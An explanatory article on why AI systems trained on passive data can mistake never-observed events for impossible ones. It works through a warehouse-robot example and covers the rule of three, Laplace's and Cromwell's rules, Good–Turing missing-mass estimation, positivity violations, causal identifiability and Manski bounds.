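# Mistaking the never-observed for the impossible in AI systems trained on passive data

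## What does it mean to mistake the never-observed for the impossible?

Many AI systems learn from recordings, such as text that people wrote, video that people filmed, and logs of what drivers or machines did. These recordings contain few examples of rare events and none of actions that nobody took. A system trained on them may then predict, plan or answer as if anything missing from its data could not happen. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem with tables of counts, where they must decide whether an empty cell represents something impossible or something that was merely not observed.

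For example, a warehouse robot might learn to move goods from a log of human drivers' trips. The log holds 300 crossings of a ramp, all on a dry floor and all without a slip. On another 33 or so trips the floor was wet, and the drivers went around the ramp. If the robot's software takes the absence of slips in the log to mean that slips can't happen, the robot will drive up the ramp when the floor is wet.

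The log is passive data, meaning records of events that the learner did not choose or influence. Such records can include someone else's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert who first tested each of five variables and then used the results. Variable D never affected variable E in those records. When they put the agent into systems where D was a main influence on E, it ran the tests, found the link and scored close to the optimum. So a learner can discover a link that never appeared in its data, at least where the records contain examples of testing and the learner can run its own tests. The warehouse log contains no such examples, and a test on a wet ramp might cause a pallet to fall.

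### Five reasons why something is missing

The log lacks a good many things besides a slip on a wet ramp, and the reasons differ.

| Why it is missing | In the warehouse | Can it happen? | Would a longer log of the same kind contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rare | A slip on the dry ramp | Yes | Sooner or later |
| Nobody tried it | Crossing the ramp in the wet | Yes | No |
| It happened, but nobody recorded it | Near-slips, where a wheel lost its grip and caught again | Yes, and it did | No |
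| A rule forbids it, or nobody needed it | Crossing the loading bay | Yes | No |
| It cannot happen | Driving through a wall | No | No |

All five look alike in the log because each has a count of zero. An analyst who also counts attempts can pick out the dry-ramp slip, which did not occur in 300 tries, but this does not help with the other four. The log contains no attempts involving the wet ramp, the loading bay or the wall, and the near-slips are not marked among the 300 successes.

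Rarity is the easiest of these to measure. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) drew a 1% sample from a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people, each described by seven attributes such as age, job status and driving licence. The full survey contained 4,282 combinations of attributes. The sample contained only 628, although these covered 78.2% of the people. The other 3,654 combinations belonged to real people whom the sample had missed. More data of the same kind would gradually fill such gaps. In the warehouse, too, 300 crossings without a slip put a statistical upper limit on the slip rate, but that limit is above zero.

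The wet ramp is different because the drivers' behaviour policy (the rule by which the people or machines in the data chose their actions) gave "cross the ramp" a probability of zero whenever the floor was wet. A thousand more trips under that policy would add a hundred detours and no wet crossings. This violates a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires every action of interest to have had some chance in every situation of interest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a system learning from a fixed dataset does not know what follows from actions that nobody took in a given state, and cannot try them to find out. Jackson, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness*, describe something similar in administrative records, where some values are certain to be missing because the people concerned had no chance of entering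 the dataset. They note that spotting these cases requires knowing how the dataset was put together.

Unrecorded events are a particular problem in text because people write to tell each other something, and they leave out much of what is common. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens all the time but is hardly ever written down. This mismatch between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world is called reporting bias. Because of it, the probability that a language model gives to a sentence is not the probability of the event. In a coin-toss example from *Express Your Doubts* (2025), the two should match if whoever reports the tosses always reports the outcome, but otherwise they may not. Picture captions have the same gap. In LAION, a large collection of captioned images, the word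 "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions, while *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that only 0.2% could teach a model about order in time ("before a game", "before an exam").

The drivers may have kept off the loading bay because of a safety rule, or because they never had a delivery on the far side. In both cases the log is the same and a robot could physically cross the bay. Of the three cases, only the wall makes a crossing impossible as well as unobserved.

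### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

Statisticians usually use only two categories for outcomes missing from the data. A sampling zero, such as the slip on the dry ramp, is possible but happens not to occur in the data. A structural zero, such as the drive through the wall, is absent because it cannot occur. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (Jackson, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of a structural zero, a three-year-old at secondary school.

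Some zeros fit neither category well. A wet crossing is possible, so its absence counts as a sampling zero, but the term is misleading because chance played no part. A disease that no doctor is looking for also produces a count of zero, even though people may be ill. *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) classifies this as a deceptive kind of structural zero. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) recommends a much longer list of categories, with separate ones for cells that are logically impossible, empty in only one population, empty through sampling, or empty because nobody observed them.

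In practice, people often use a rule to decide whether something they haven't observed is impossible. *Analysis of compositions of microbiomes with bias correction* presents a method for comparing bacterial communities that treats a type of bacterium as a structural zero, meaning truly absent, in a group of samples if it appears in none of them. The Montreal study uses a milder rule. Its feasibility score accepts an artificial person as valid only if the same combination of attributes occurs somewhere in the full survey. But the full survey covers about 4% of the region's population, so some of the combinations it rejects probably belong to real people.

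### Transitions, world models and support

The missing piece in a robot's data is usually a transition, a step from one state to the next after a given action. At the foot of the dry ramp (the state), driving forward (the action) leads to the top of the ramp or, with some small probability, to a slip. A robot that has only a log must estimate those probabilities from it. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often after a given action, and some produce a video of the predicted future. Engineers use world models to test control programs without risking a robot, to choose between actions, and to make artificial training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that good-looking predictions are not enough for any of these uses, because the model must also distinguish actions that work from actions that fail.

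The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. In the cleanest case, then, the error is a learned distribution whose support is smaller than the world's. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a working version for actions. Let Pr_D(a | s) be the share of times that action a follows state s in the dataset D. The behavioural support at s is then

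supp_D(s) = { a : Pr_D(a | s) > ε }

where ε is a small threshold above zero. At the foot of the wet ramp this set contains the detour and nothing else. In a state that never occurs in the data it is empty. Ni and colleagues insist that an action's absence from the set reflects uncertainty and is no evidence that the action is bad.

### Three forms of the error

The simplest form of this mistake is to give a never-observed event a probability of exactly zero. Simple counting does this when, for example, no slips in 300 crossings gives an estimate of 0/300. Evidence cannot change that estimate, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. Schomaker (2016), in *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models*, calls zero a singularity, since a system with that estimate cannot distinguish a physical impossibility from a lack of data.

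A probability can also be above zero but far too low. Suppose that wheels slip on one wet crossing in 500, and that a sensor gives a certain reading a thousand times as often during a slip as at other times. After that reading, a robot that starts from one in 500 will put the chance of a slip at about two in three. A robot that starts from one in a billion will raise its estimate to only one in a million and drive on. A robot that starts from zero will stay at zero and also drive on. Only the robot that starts from zero has the wrong support, but both robots that drive on behave the same way on the ramp. Ni and colleagues warn of a similar effect on choices. Once learning from a fixed dataset has brought an action's probability close to zero, the action may be hard to recover, even if further experience would have shown it to be a good one.

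The error can also arise after the model has made its prediction, when a plan or an answer ignores an outcome that the model gave a probability above zero. Suppose the model correctly gives a slip a probability of one in 500, but the planner considers only the most likely result of each step. If a slip would destroy 10,000 minutes of work and the detour takes five extra minutes, crossing has an expected loss of 20 minutes and the detour is the better choice. The planner still chooses to cross, because it treats one in 500 as zero. Schomaker's example is a young primate that meets a snake. If a bite means death, the exact chance of a bite hardly matters, and the animal only needs to know whether it is zero. A chatbot makes the equivalent error when it gives the most likely answer and adds that nothing else could happen.

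A robot that drives up the wet ramp may have a model that gives slipping zero probability, a model that gives it a tiny probability, or a model that gives it a reasonable probability that the planner never used. The robot behaves the same way in all three cases, but changing the model won't fix a planner that ignores its predictions.

### The opposite error

The obvious alternative to giving unseen outcomes zero probability is to give each of them a little, a practice called smoothing. Schomaker objects that this does harm when an outcome really is impossible. A robot that makes this opposite error, treating the impossible as possible, will waste time and battery on plans that go through the wall. Biologists who count microbes track both errors. *Beware to ignore the rare* counts it as an error when a program fills in a species that was truly absent, and also when it leaves at zero a species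 that was present but undetected.

Very low probabilities assigned to impossible outcomes can add up to a large total because there are so many of these outcomes. According to *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024), impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old veteran, often make up more than 90% of the cells in a real table. If a million impossible outcomes each have a probability of one in ten million, together they take up a tenth of the total probability.

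*Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) uses Korean travel surveys of just over a million people to compare programs that learn from a small sample and then generate an artificial population. It reports a tradeoff between recall, the share of real people whose combination of attributes appears in the artificial population, and precision, the share of artificial people whose combination exists in the full data. Among older models, whose scores come from an earlier study, the most precise had 89.2% precision and 74.1% recall, while the one with the highest recall had 82.3% recall and 74.1% precision.

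However, a better model can make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which adding probability to everything unseen cannot do. Their own model, of a type that learns to turn noise into data, reached 83.8% recall at 81.1% precision. In the Montreal study, an extra training term that pushed the generator towards variety increased its recovery of missing but real combinations from 60.0% to 70.6%, and the share of valid people from 89.8% to 91.9%.

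Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also prove a theoretical limit in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They consider an unknown language K, the set of all valid strings, and a generator that learns from a growing random sample of it. The generator should eventually be able to produce every string in K that it has not yet seen, and nothing outside K. Giving probability zero to a valid string is mode collapse, and producing an invalid one is hallucination. They prove that for most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class, which includes models that write text piece by piece, can avoid both, however many valid examples it sees. This is partly because a sample of valid strings may fit a small language as well as a large one. The generator may therefore miss most of K if it keeps to the small language, or produce invalid strings if it goes beyond it.

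That theorem concerns exact coverage, and the limits are less severe when the requirements are looser. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator that must produce the more plausible strings early, each before a deadline. If the generator must eventually stop producing invalid strings, then for some languages there will be times when it has produced almost none of the language by the deadlines. If it may keep producing invalid strings at a rate that shrinks towards zero, and the deadlines are generous enough, it can cover half the language. Half is the best possible because an opponent in this setting can produce the other half first.

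Kalavasis and colleagues also found that, for any countable collection of languages, the conflict disappears once the learner sees negative examples, which are strings from outside K. For a robot, the closest equivalent is a record of failures. Xu and colleagues altered successful robot actions, ran the altered versions to see which ones failed, and trained a world model further on the results. On one set of simulated tasks, this model predicted success for 30.17% of the actions that failed, compared with 79.55% for a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. The model trained on the altered actions was much better at telling failures from successes, but it also predicted failure for 38.0% of the actions that succeeded, compared with 31.0% for the other model.

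## How much does an absence from the data prove?

The log of the dry ramp holds 300 crossings and no slips. How strongly this counts against slipping depends on how often a log would come out clean if slips could happen. Suppose that wheels slip on a fraction e of dry crossings, and that every crossing carries the same risk whatever happened on the others. One crossing goes well with probability 1 − e, so n crossings in a row go well with probability

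(1 − e)^n

If wheels slip on one crossing in 500, the chance of recording no slips in 300 crossings is about 55%, so a clean log would be no surprise. That chance falls to 4.9% at a slip rate of 1%, and to about one in five million at 5%. A clean log is therefore strong evidence against frequent slips but hardly any evidence against rare ones.

### The rule of three

A common way to draw the line is to find the slip rate at which a clean log would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and so

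e ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 crossings without the event, the limit is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications. They state the rule for more than 30 patients. It is less accurate for only 10 trials, giving 30% when the exact limit is 26%.

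The number of trials can be smaller than it looks. Suppose trucks slip only on days when oil has leaked onto the ramp, nearly every truck slips on those days, and the 300 crossings took place over 10 days. The log then amounts to 10 trials, and up to 26% of days could be oily. The limit also applies only to crossings like those in the log, none of which were on a wet ramp.

### Choosing a single estimate

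A planner that weighs a slip against a detour needs an estimate of the slip rate as well as a limit. Simple counting gives 0/300. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that happened s times in n trials as

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

For the ramp this is 1/302, or about 0.33%. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every slip rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first crossing. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary crossings to the log, one with a slip and one without.

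The prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, matters more than usual when the count is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that Laplace's prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is often absurd. Other standard priors meant to reflect no prior knowledge give quite different answers. After 10 trials without an event, Laplace's prior gives a 95% upper limit of 23.8% on the rate, and other priors from the same family can bring that limit as close to zero as one likes.

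To remedy this, they use whatever else is known. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

A high limit isn't always the cautious choice, either, because overestimating one risk can make another look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the false-positive rate as zero would make it certain that she had the disorder, which affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for that rate, and with that figure her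 chance of having the disorder is about 2%. Winkler and his co-authors combined the record with expert opinion, estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, and put her chance at 5.3%.

Adding the limits for separate risks also gives too high a limit for the total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Suppose a route has ten ramps and trucks have driven the whole route 300 times without a slip. Applying the rule to each ramp and adding the results gives a limit of 10% per trip, while applying it once to the whole trip gives 1%. The larger figure assumes that all ten ramps are as bad as the evidence for each allows, which the log makes very unlikely.

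### Impossible or merely rare?

Laplace's prior spreads probability over a continuous range of slip rates, so it gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, which would mean that slips are impossible. A robot that starts from this prior will keep that probability at zero, however long the log. To let the robot weigh this hypothesis against the others, someone has to give it a positive probability of its own in the prior.

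Suppose that an engineer gives even odds to two hypotheses, "slips are impossible" and "slips occur in 1% of crossings". If slips are impossible, a clean log is certain. If they occur at 1%, its probability is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. After 300 clean crossings, the probability that slips are impossible is therefore

1/(1 + 0.049) ≈ 95%

This apparent near-proof depends on the alternative hypothesis and the starting odds. If the alternative is that slips occur once in 10,000 crossings, the log would still have a 97% chance of being clean, so a clean log raises the probability that slips are impossible only from 50% to about 51%. If the alternative is the original 1% but the engineer starts out 99% sure that slips can happen, the same log puts the probability that they are impossible at about 17%. A single genuine slip would reduce that probability to zero in every case.

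### Detection probability

The calculation also assumes that the log records every slip. Suppose it records only one in ten. A true slip rate of 1% then produces a recorded slip on 0.1% of crossings, and the probability of a log with no slips in 300 crossings is 0.999^300, or about 74%. Starting again from even odds, the probability that slips are impossible rises only to 1/(1 + 0.74), or about 57%. Getting back to 95% would take about 3,000 crossings without a recorded slip. The upper limit from the rule of three also becomes ten times higher, since a limit of 1% on recorded slips allows an actual slip rate of 10%.

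An event's detection probability is the chance that it enters the record if it happens. Ecologists have to account for this whenever a survey finds no frogs at a pond, because frogs may have been there but kept quiet. Their occupancy models use repeat visits to separate the share of sites where a species lives from the chance that one visit detects it there.

For example, suppose a team visits 100 ponds twice. It hears frogs at 20 ponds on the first visit, and at 8 of those 20 on the second. Frogs live at all 20, so the team seems to detect them on about 40% of visits, and would miss them on both visits 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The second visit also turns up frogs at 12 new ponds, for a total of 32. That should be about 64% of the ponds with frogs, so about 50 ponds have them. This means frogs probably live at about 18 of the 68 ponds where the team heard none.

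This works only if frogs stay put between visits and are about equally easy to hear everywhere. If some ponds have only a few frogs that seldom call, those ponds are the most likely to stay silent, and the estimate of 18 will be too low. The calculation will miss any species that never calls.

The operator can't estimate the detection probability from the warehouse log alone, because the log contains no slips. The operator would have to film a ramp where slips are common and count how many of the filmed slips reach the log. Nobody ever records near-slips, so their detection probability is zero, and their absence from the log doesn't change the odds that they happen, even after a million crossings.

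### Cromwell's rule

On the wet ramp, no sensor reading could raise a robot's estimate of the probability of a slip if that estimate started at zero. If the robot then slips, the slip had probability zero under the only hypothesis it considers, so Bayes' rule requires it to divide zero by zero and gives no answer. If the software allows for sensor faults, the robot will instead treat every slip as a sensor fault.

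The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The probability can be tiny. Lindley suggested one in a million for the moon being made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of cheese could still change one's mind. A robot that starts with a one-in-a-million probability that slips can happen will reach even odds after two independent readings, each a thousand times as likely if slips can happen as if they can't.

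The rule allows near certainty that a truck can't drive through a wall. But that confidence comes from knowing about walls and trucks, because the log contains no attempts to drive through one.

### The total probability of everything unseen

All of these methods require someone to name the missing event first, but a log also lacks events that nobody thought to list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a problem of this kind while breaking Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. Their method, Good–Turing estimation, gives the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes not yet seen.

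Suppose that the log also notes what type of load the truck carried on each of the 300 crossings.

| Times a type appears | Number of types | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| 3 to 10 times | 9 | 51 |
| More than 10 times | 8 | 225 |
| Total | 35 | 300 |

The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations whose type appears exactly once, here 12/300, or 4%. So there is about a 4% chance that the next truck will carry a type of load that isn't in the log. This works because each logged crossing can stand in for the next one if you remove it and check whether its load type appears among the other 299. For 12 of the 300, it doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same share to predict a minimum rate at which language models invent facts.

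The mathematics uses the formula for a clean log again. A type with probability p stays unseen through n crossings with probability (1 − p)^n, and if it does, it adds p to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and if it does, it adds 1/n to the estimate. Summing over all types gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n

expected estimate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

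Being right on average would be little use if the missing mass varied widely from one log to the next. McAllester and Ortiz, in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved that it doesn't. The chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε is at most e^(−nε²), where this e is the constant 2.718, and the same bound holds for falling short. It applies whatever the probabilities of the individual types. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, combine this with a bound on the estimate's own variation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no higher than the estimate plus

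(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

and no lower than the estimate minus the same margin and a further 1/n. For 300 crossings and δ = 5%, the margin is 29 percentage points, so the unseen loads could have a total probability of anything from 0 to 33%. With 30,000 crossings the margin is 2.9 points. These margins have to hold for the worst possible distribution, and typical errors are much smaller.

The guarantee limits the error in percentage points. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the ratio of the estimate to the truth may not converge to one unless the distribution meets certain conditions. This matters for small risks. If the log's only two possible outcomes are "slip" and "no slip", and "no slip" appears all 300 times, then no outcome appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The rule of three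 works better for a single event that can be named in advance.

### A total without names

The 4% is a total for all the missing loads, which could be one fairly common type or forty very rare ones. Anne Chao's formula from ecology estimates the minimum number of unseen types as the square of the number of types that appear once, divided by twice the number that appear twice. Here that is 144/12, or 12 types, but we can't tell from either figure which loads are missing.

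Someone who chooses a category before looking at the log can estimate the chance of seeing a new type in that category alone. If 3 of the 12 types that appear once are hazardous, the estimated chance of a new hazardous type on the next crossing is 3/300, or 1%. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the error of such an estimate shrinks with more data at the same rate as the error for the whole missing mass.

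Bubeck and his co-authors use this estimate to decide where to look. Their problem comes from electricity grids, where operators may face more than 100,000 possible failures and have only minutes to simulate them. Given several ways of generating failures to test, their algorithm estimates how likely each one is to produce a dangerous failure not yet seen, adds a margin for uncertainty, and draws the next test from the one with the highest total. This helps operators find dangerous failures sooner, although it can't be used to predict exactly which one they will find next.

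The Good–Turing total also doesn't separate the possible from the impossible when the source of the data can produce both. *NOVA* (2026), which analyses the use of AI to discover new knowledge, applies Good–Turing to a generator that sometimes produces invalid candidates. The estimate covers valid and invalid novelties together, so it is only an upper limit on the valid ones.

### When observations depend on each other

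Good–Turing assumes that observations are independent, but logged observations often are not. If a lorry delivers forty pallets of one type, forty crossings in a row carry the same load. Hardly any type then appears exactly once, even if most types are still unseen.

*Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an extreme case. Items come from a very large set, and each one repeats at least once before the next begins. Only the first and last items in the record, whose runs may be cut short, can appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate therefore falls towards zero as the record grows. But whenever a run ends, the next item is almost certainly new. If runs of two and three steps are equally common, the next observation is new about 40% of the time.

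*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) adapts the method to Markov chains, sequences in which the next item depends only on the current one. The adapted method estimates the long-run share of the sequence made up of items not yet seen. For each observation, it ignores other observations within a certain window and checks whether the item appears anywhere else. The estimate is the share of observations for which it doesn't. In the warehouse, this roughly means comparing each load only with loads from other deliveries.

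The window has to be somewhat longer than the chain's mixing time, the number of steps it takes for the chain's state to become nearly independent of where it started. The mean squared error is then at most proportional to the window length divided by n. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, 3,000 crossings with a mixing time of 30 provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. In a simulated chain that stayed put about half the time, the error of ordinary Good–Turing did not shrink as the sequence grew, but the error with a window of 8 did.

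Pananjady and his co-authors also tried the method on *A Tale of Two Cities*, where each word depends on more than the one before it. A passage of 600 words typically lacked words that make up about 45% of the novel's text, and a passage of 19,200 words lacked about 10%. The method's estimates were close to the true figures, with a small error for the shorter passages.

This method covers unseen states, such as words or places, but a robot also needs to know about unseen transitions. It may have reached the foot of the ramp 300 times without seeing everything that can happen there. Counting each pair of successive states as one item would extend the method to transitions, but the result would be an average over the whole log. A total of 1% could mean that every place has a small chance of an unseen transition, or that a single place, visited on 1% of steps, is always followed by a transition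 missing from the log.

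## Why can more passive data fail to settle what is possible?

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both rely on counting what happened when somebody tried something. Nobody used the ramp when it was wet, so a longer log from the same drivers would make the estimated slip rate for the dry ramp more precise but add no information about the wet ramp.

### Positivity and its violations

The wet ramp violates positivity, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define as

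P(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0

for every action a of interest and every situation z that occurs in the population. Here ε is a fixed minimum, and Z stands for the factors that affect both the choice of action and the outcome. In the warehouse, P(cross | wet) = 0.

An action with a probability above zero can also be missing by chance from a sample that is too small. Zivich and his co-authors call this a stochastic violation. In a deterministic violation, such as the one on the wet ramp, the action had no real chance of occurring. Zivich and his co-authors illustrate the difference with an invented sample of 246 people who differ in two yes/no traits, V and W.

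| Group | Took the action | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1, W = 1 | 17 | 50 |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 38 | 26 |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 75 | 25 |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 15 | 0 |

The sample could come from a population in which everyone with V = 0 and W = 0 has to take the action, or from one in which 1% of that group don't take it. If 1% don't, there is still an 86% chance (0.99^15) that a sample of 15 people from that group would leave the cell empty. A sample about 20 times as large would have about a 95% chance of filling it. If everyone in the group has to take the action, no sample is large enough to fill it. Zivich and colleagues note that telling the two populations apart takes background knowledge, because the table is compatible with both.

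A computer program may fill the gap without anyone noticing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave sensible estimates for this table when each final branch had to hold at least 10 people, but with a minimum of five it could give the missing action a probability of exactly zero. More detailed records also create more gaps. If the log records humidity to several decimal places, hardly any two trips share the same situation, and most situations have only one action on record.

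### Two models with the same log

Suppose drivers cross the ramp whenever the floor is dry and detour whenever it is wet. An engineer considers two causal models. In the rough-ramp model, wheels never slip. In the smooth-ramp model, they slip on every wet crossing but never on a dry one.

| Floor | Driver's choice | Share of trips | Rough-ramp model | Smooth-ramp model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Cross | 90% | No slip | No slip |
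| Wet | Detour | 10% | No slip | No slip |
| Wet | Cross | 0% | No slip | Slip |

The models differ only in the last row, which never occurs. Every trip in the log is equally probable under both models, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An engineer who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million trips. Testing the models on trips held back from training doesn't help either, because both predict those trips perfectly.

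Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. In a system of yes/no variables, each combination of inputs missing from the data doubles the number of models that fit perfectly, so 20 missing combinations allow more than a million models. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the system. If two of these models disagree about a share d of the interventions in question, any learning method will have an expected error rate of at least d/2 for at least one of the systems that fit the data. If the only question is what happens on a wet crossing, d is 100%, and no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 50%.

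They also show the effect in image recognition. Each image contained three handwritten digits. The first digit selected one of the other two, and the label depended on whether the selected digit was 5 or more. Digits of 5 or more were always reddish and lower digits greenish, so a rule based on colour gave the same labels as a rule based on shape. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured or swapped single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edited images, because they had learned the colour rule.

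The researchers then gave one digit in ten a random colour, so that some training images contained mismatches. This time more data helped, and the error on edited images fell to 3%. The warehouse equivalent would be drivers crossing on a small share of wet trips.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between seeing, doing and imagining. P(slip | cross) is the slip rate in the log on trips where drivers chose to cross. P(slip | do(cross)) is the slip rate if someone made every truck cross, whatever the weather. In the rough-ramp model, both are zero. In the smooth-ramp model, P(slip | cross) is also zero, but P(slip | do(cross)) is 10%.

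Passive data can even make a drug look beneficial when it would lower survival overall. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. If they take the drug, they all survive, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have a visible symptom that the others lack, and physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

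If the records include the symptom, and the analyst knows that physicians based their choice on nothing else relevant, the analyst can recover the 25%. The analyst calculates survival separately for treated patients with and without the symptom, then weights the two figures by the shares of the population with and without it. The same method fails on the ramp because it needs the slip rate among wet crossings. There are no wet crossings, so that rate would be zero divided by zero.

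Positivity can also fail for a trait that nobody recorded. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the patients take a drug, and half of each group recover. These figures are consistent with a useless drug, but also with one that would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75% if everyone took it. The drug would have that effect if a quarter of all patients could recover only with it and none of them happened to get it.

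The causal hierarchy theorem, which they prove, generalizes this. For almost every causal system, complete data from passive observation are not enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions, and complete data from interventions are not enough to answer every question about what would have happened under different circumstances. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The first limit has no exceptions, because every system has a counterpart that produces the same passive observations but responds differently to some intervention.

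The theorem applies when nobody knows anything about the system beyond the data. Bareinboim and his co-authors stress that it doesn't rule out causal conclusions from passive data. Partial knowledge of what causes what is often sufficient to draw them, as it was with the drug.

Without such knowledge, passive data can leave out a lot. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the missing information grows in proportion to n² for some systems of n variables, even with unlimited passive data. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit in practice. When a model learned passively from a computer system, its error levelled off and stayed high, while the error of a model that learned from chosen interventions kept falling with each measurement.

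### Bounds without further assumptions

The log does still limit what could happen if trucks always used the ramp. Let q be the unknown slip rate that the trips with detours would have had if the drivers had crossed. Then

slip rate under "always cross" = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the slip rate lies between 0 and 10%. Such ranges are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They hold whatever the reasons for the drivers' choices, but they ignore sampling error. Applying the rule of three to the 300 crossings would raise the upper end to about 10.9%. A longer log would bring the upper end back towards 10% but never below it, because that 10% comes from trips on which nobody crossed. For wet trips alone, the range is 0 to 100%.

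*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies the same method to any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. If a slip can cause a loss of up to 10,000 minutes of work, the expected loss from always crossing is between 0 and 1,000 minutes per trip. If nobody knows the maximum loss, the expected loss has no upper bound.

Comparing two actions is harder, because each trip or patient shows the result of only one. In the drug example, 29% of patients took the drug. Without information about the symptom, the bounds on survival are 21.5% to 92.5% if everyone took the drug and 22.7% to 51.7% if nobody did. So the drug could raise survival by as much as 70 percentage points or lower it by as much as 30. For a yes/no outcome, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show which action is better.

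Another option is to ask a question that can be answered from the log. Zivich and his co-authors suggest changing the population or the policy under study. The policy "cross when dry, detour when wet" requires no wet crossings, and the log contains plenty of evidence about how often someone following it would slip.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Khan and his co-authors mainly study smoothness, an assumption that limits how fast the average outcome can change as conditions change. Suppose a sensor grades dampness from 0 to 10, and drivers crossed without slipping at grades up to 3. If the slip rate can rise by at most two percentage points per grade, it is at most 10% at grade 8. If no trip was wetter than grade 8, always crossing would cause slips on at most 1% of trips, compared with up to 10% without the assumption.

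This assumption fails if grip disappears suddenly, for example when water freezes, and crossings at grades 0 to 3 can't show whether it does. Khan and colleagues recommend trying different limits to see how much the conclusion depends on them. With a limit of 20 percentage points per grade, the slip rate at grade 8 could be anything up to 100%, so the assumption would hardly help.

The seemingly safer assumption that more water never makes the ramp less slippery still leaves the upper end of the range at 10%, because it implies that a wet crossing is at least as risky as a dry one. Lowering the upper end would require a record of safe crossings in even wetter conditions. The assumption could also be wrong, since a dusty floor may be more slippery when slightly wet than when soaked.

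A much stronger assumption is that the trips with detours would have gone as well as the others if the drivers had crossed. That narrows the range to a single value, zero. The assumption fails if drivers had good reasons to go around, as they did here. Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2024), in *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness*, calculate the range when hidden reasons may influence the choice up to some limit. As the limit rises, the range widens until it matches the range with no assumption.

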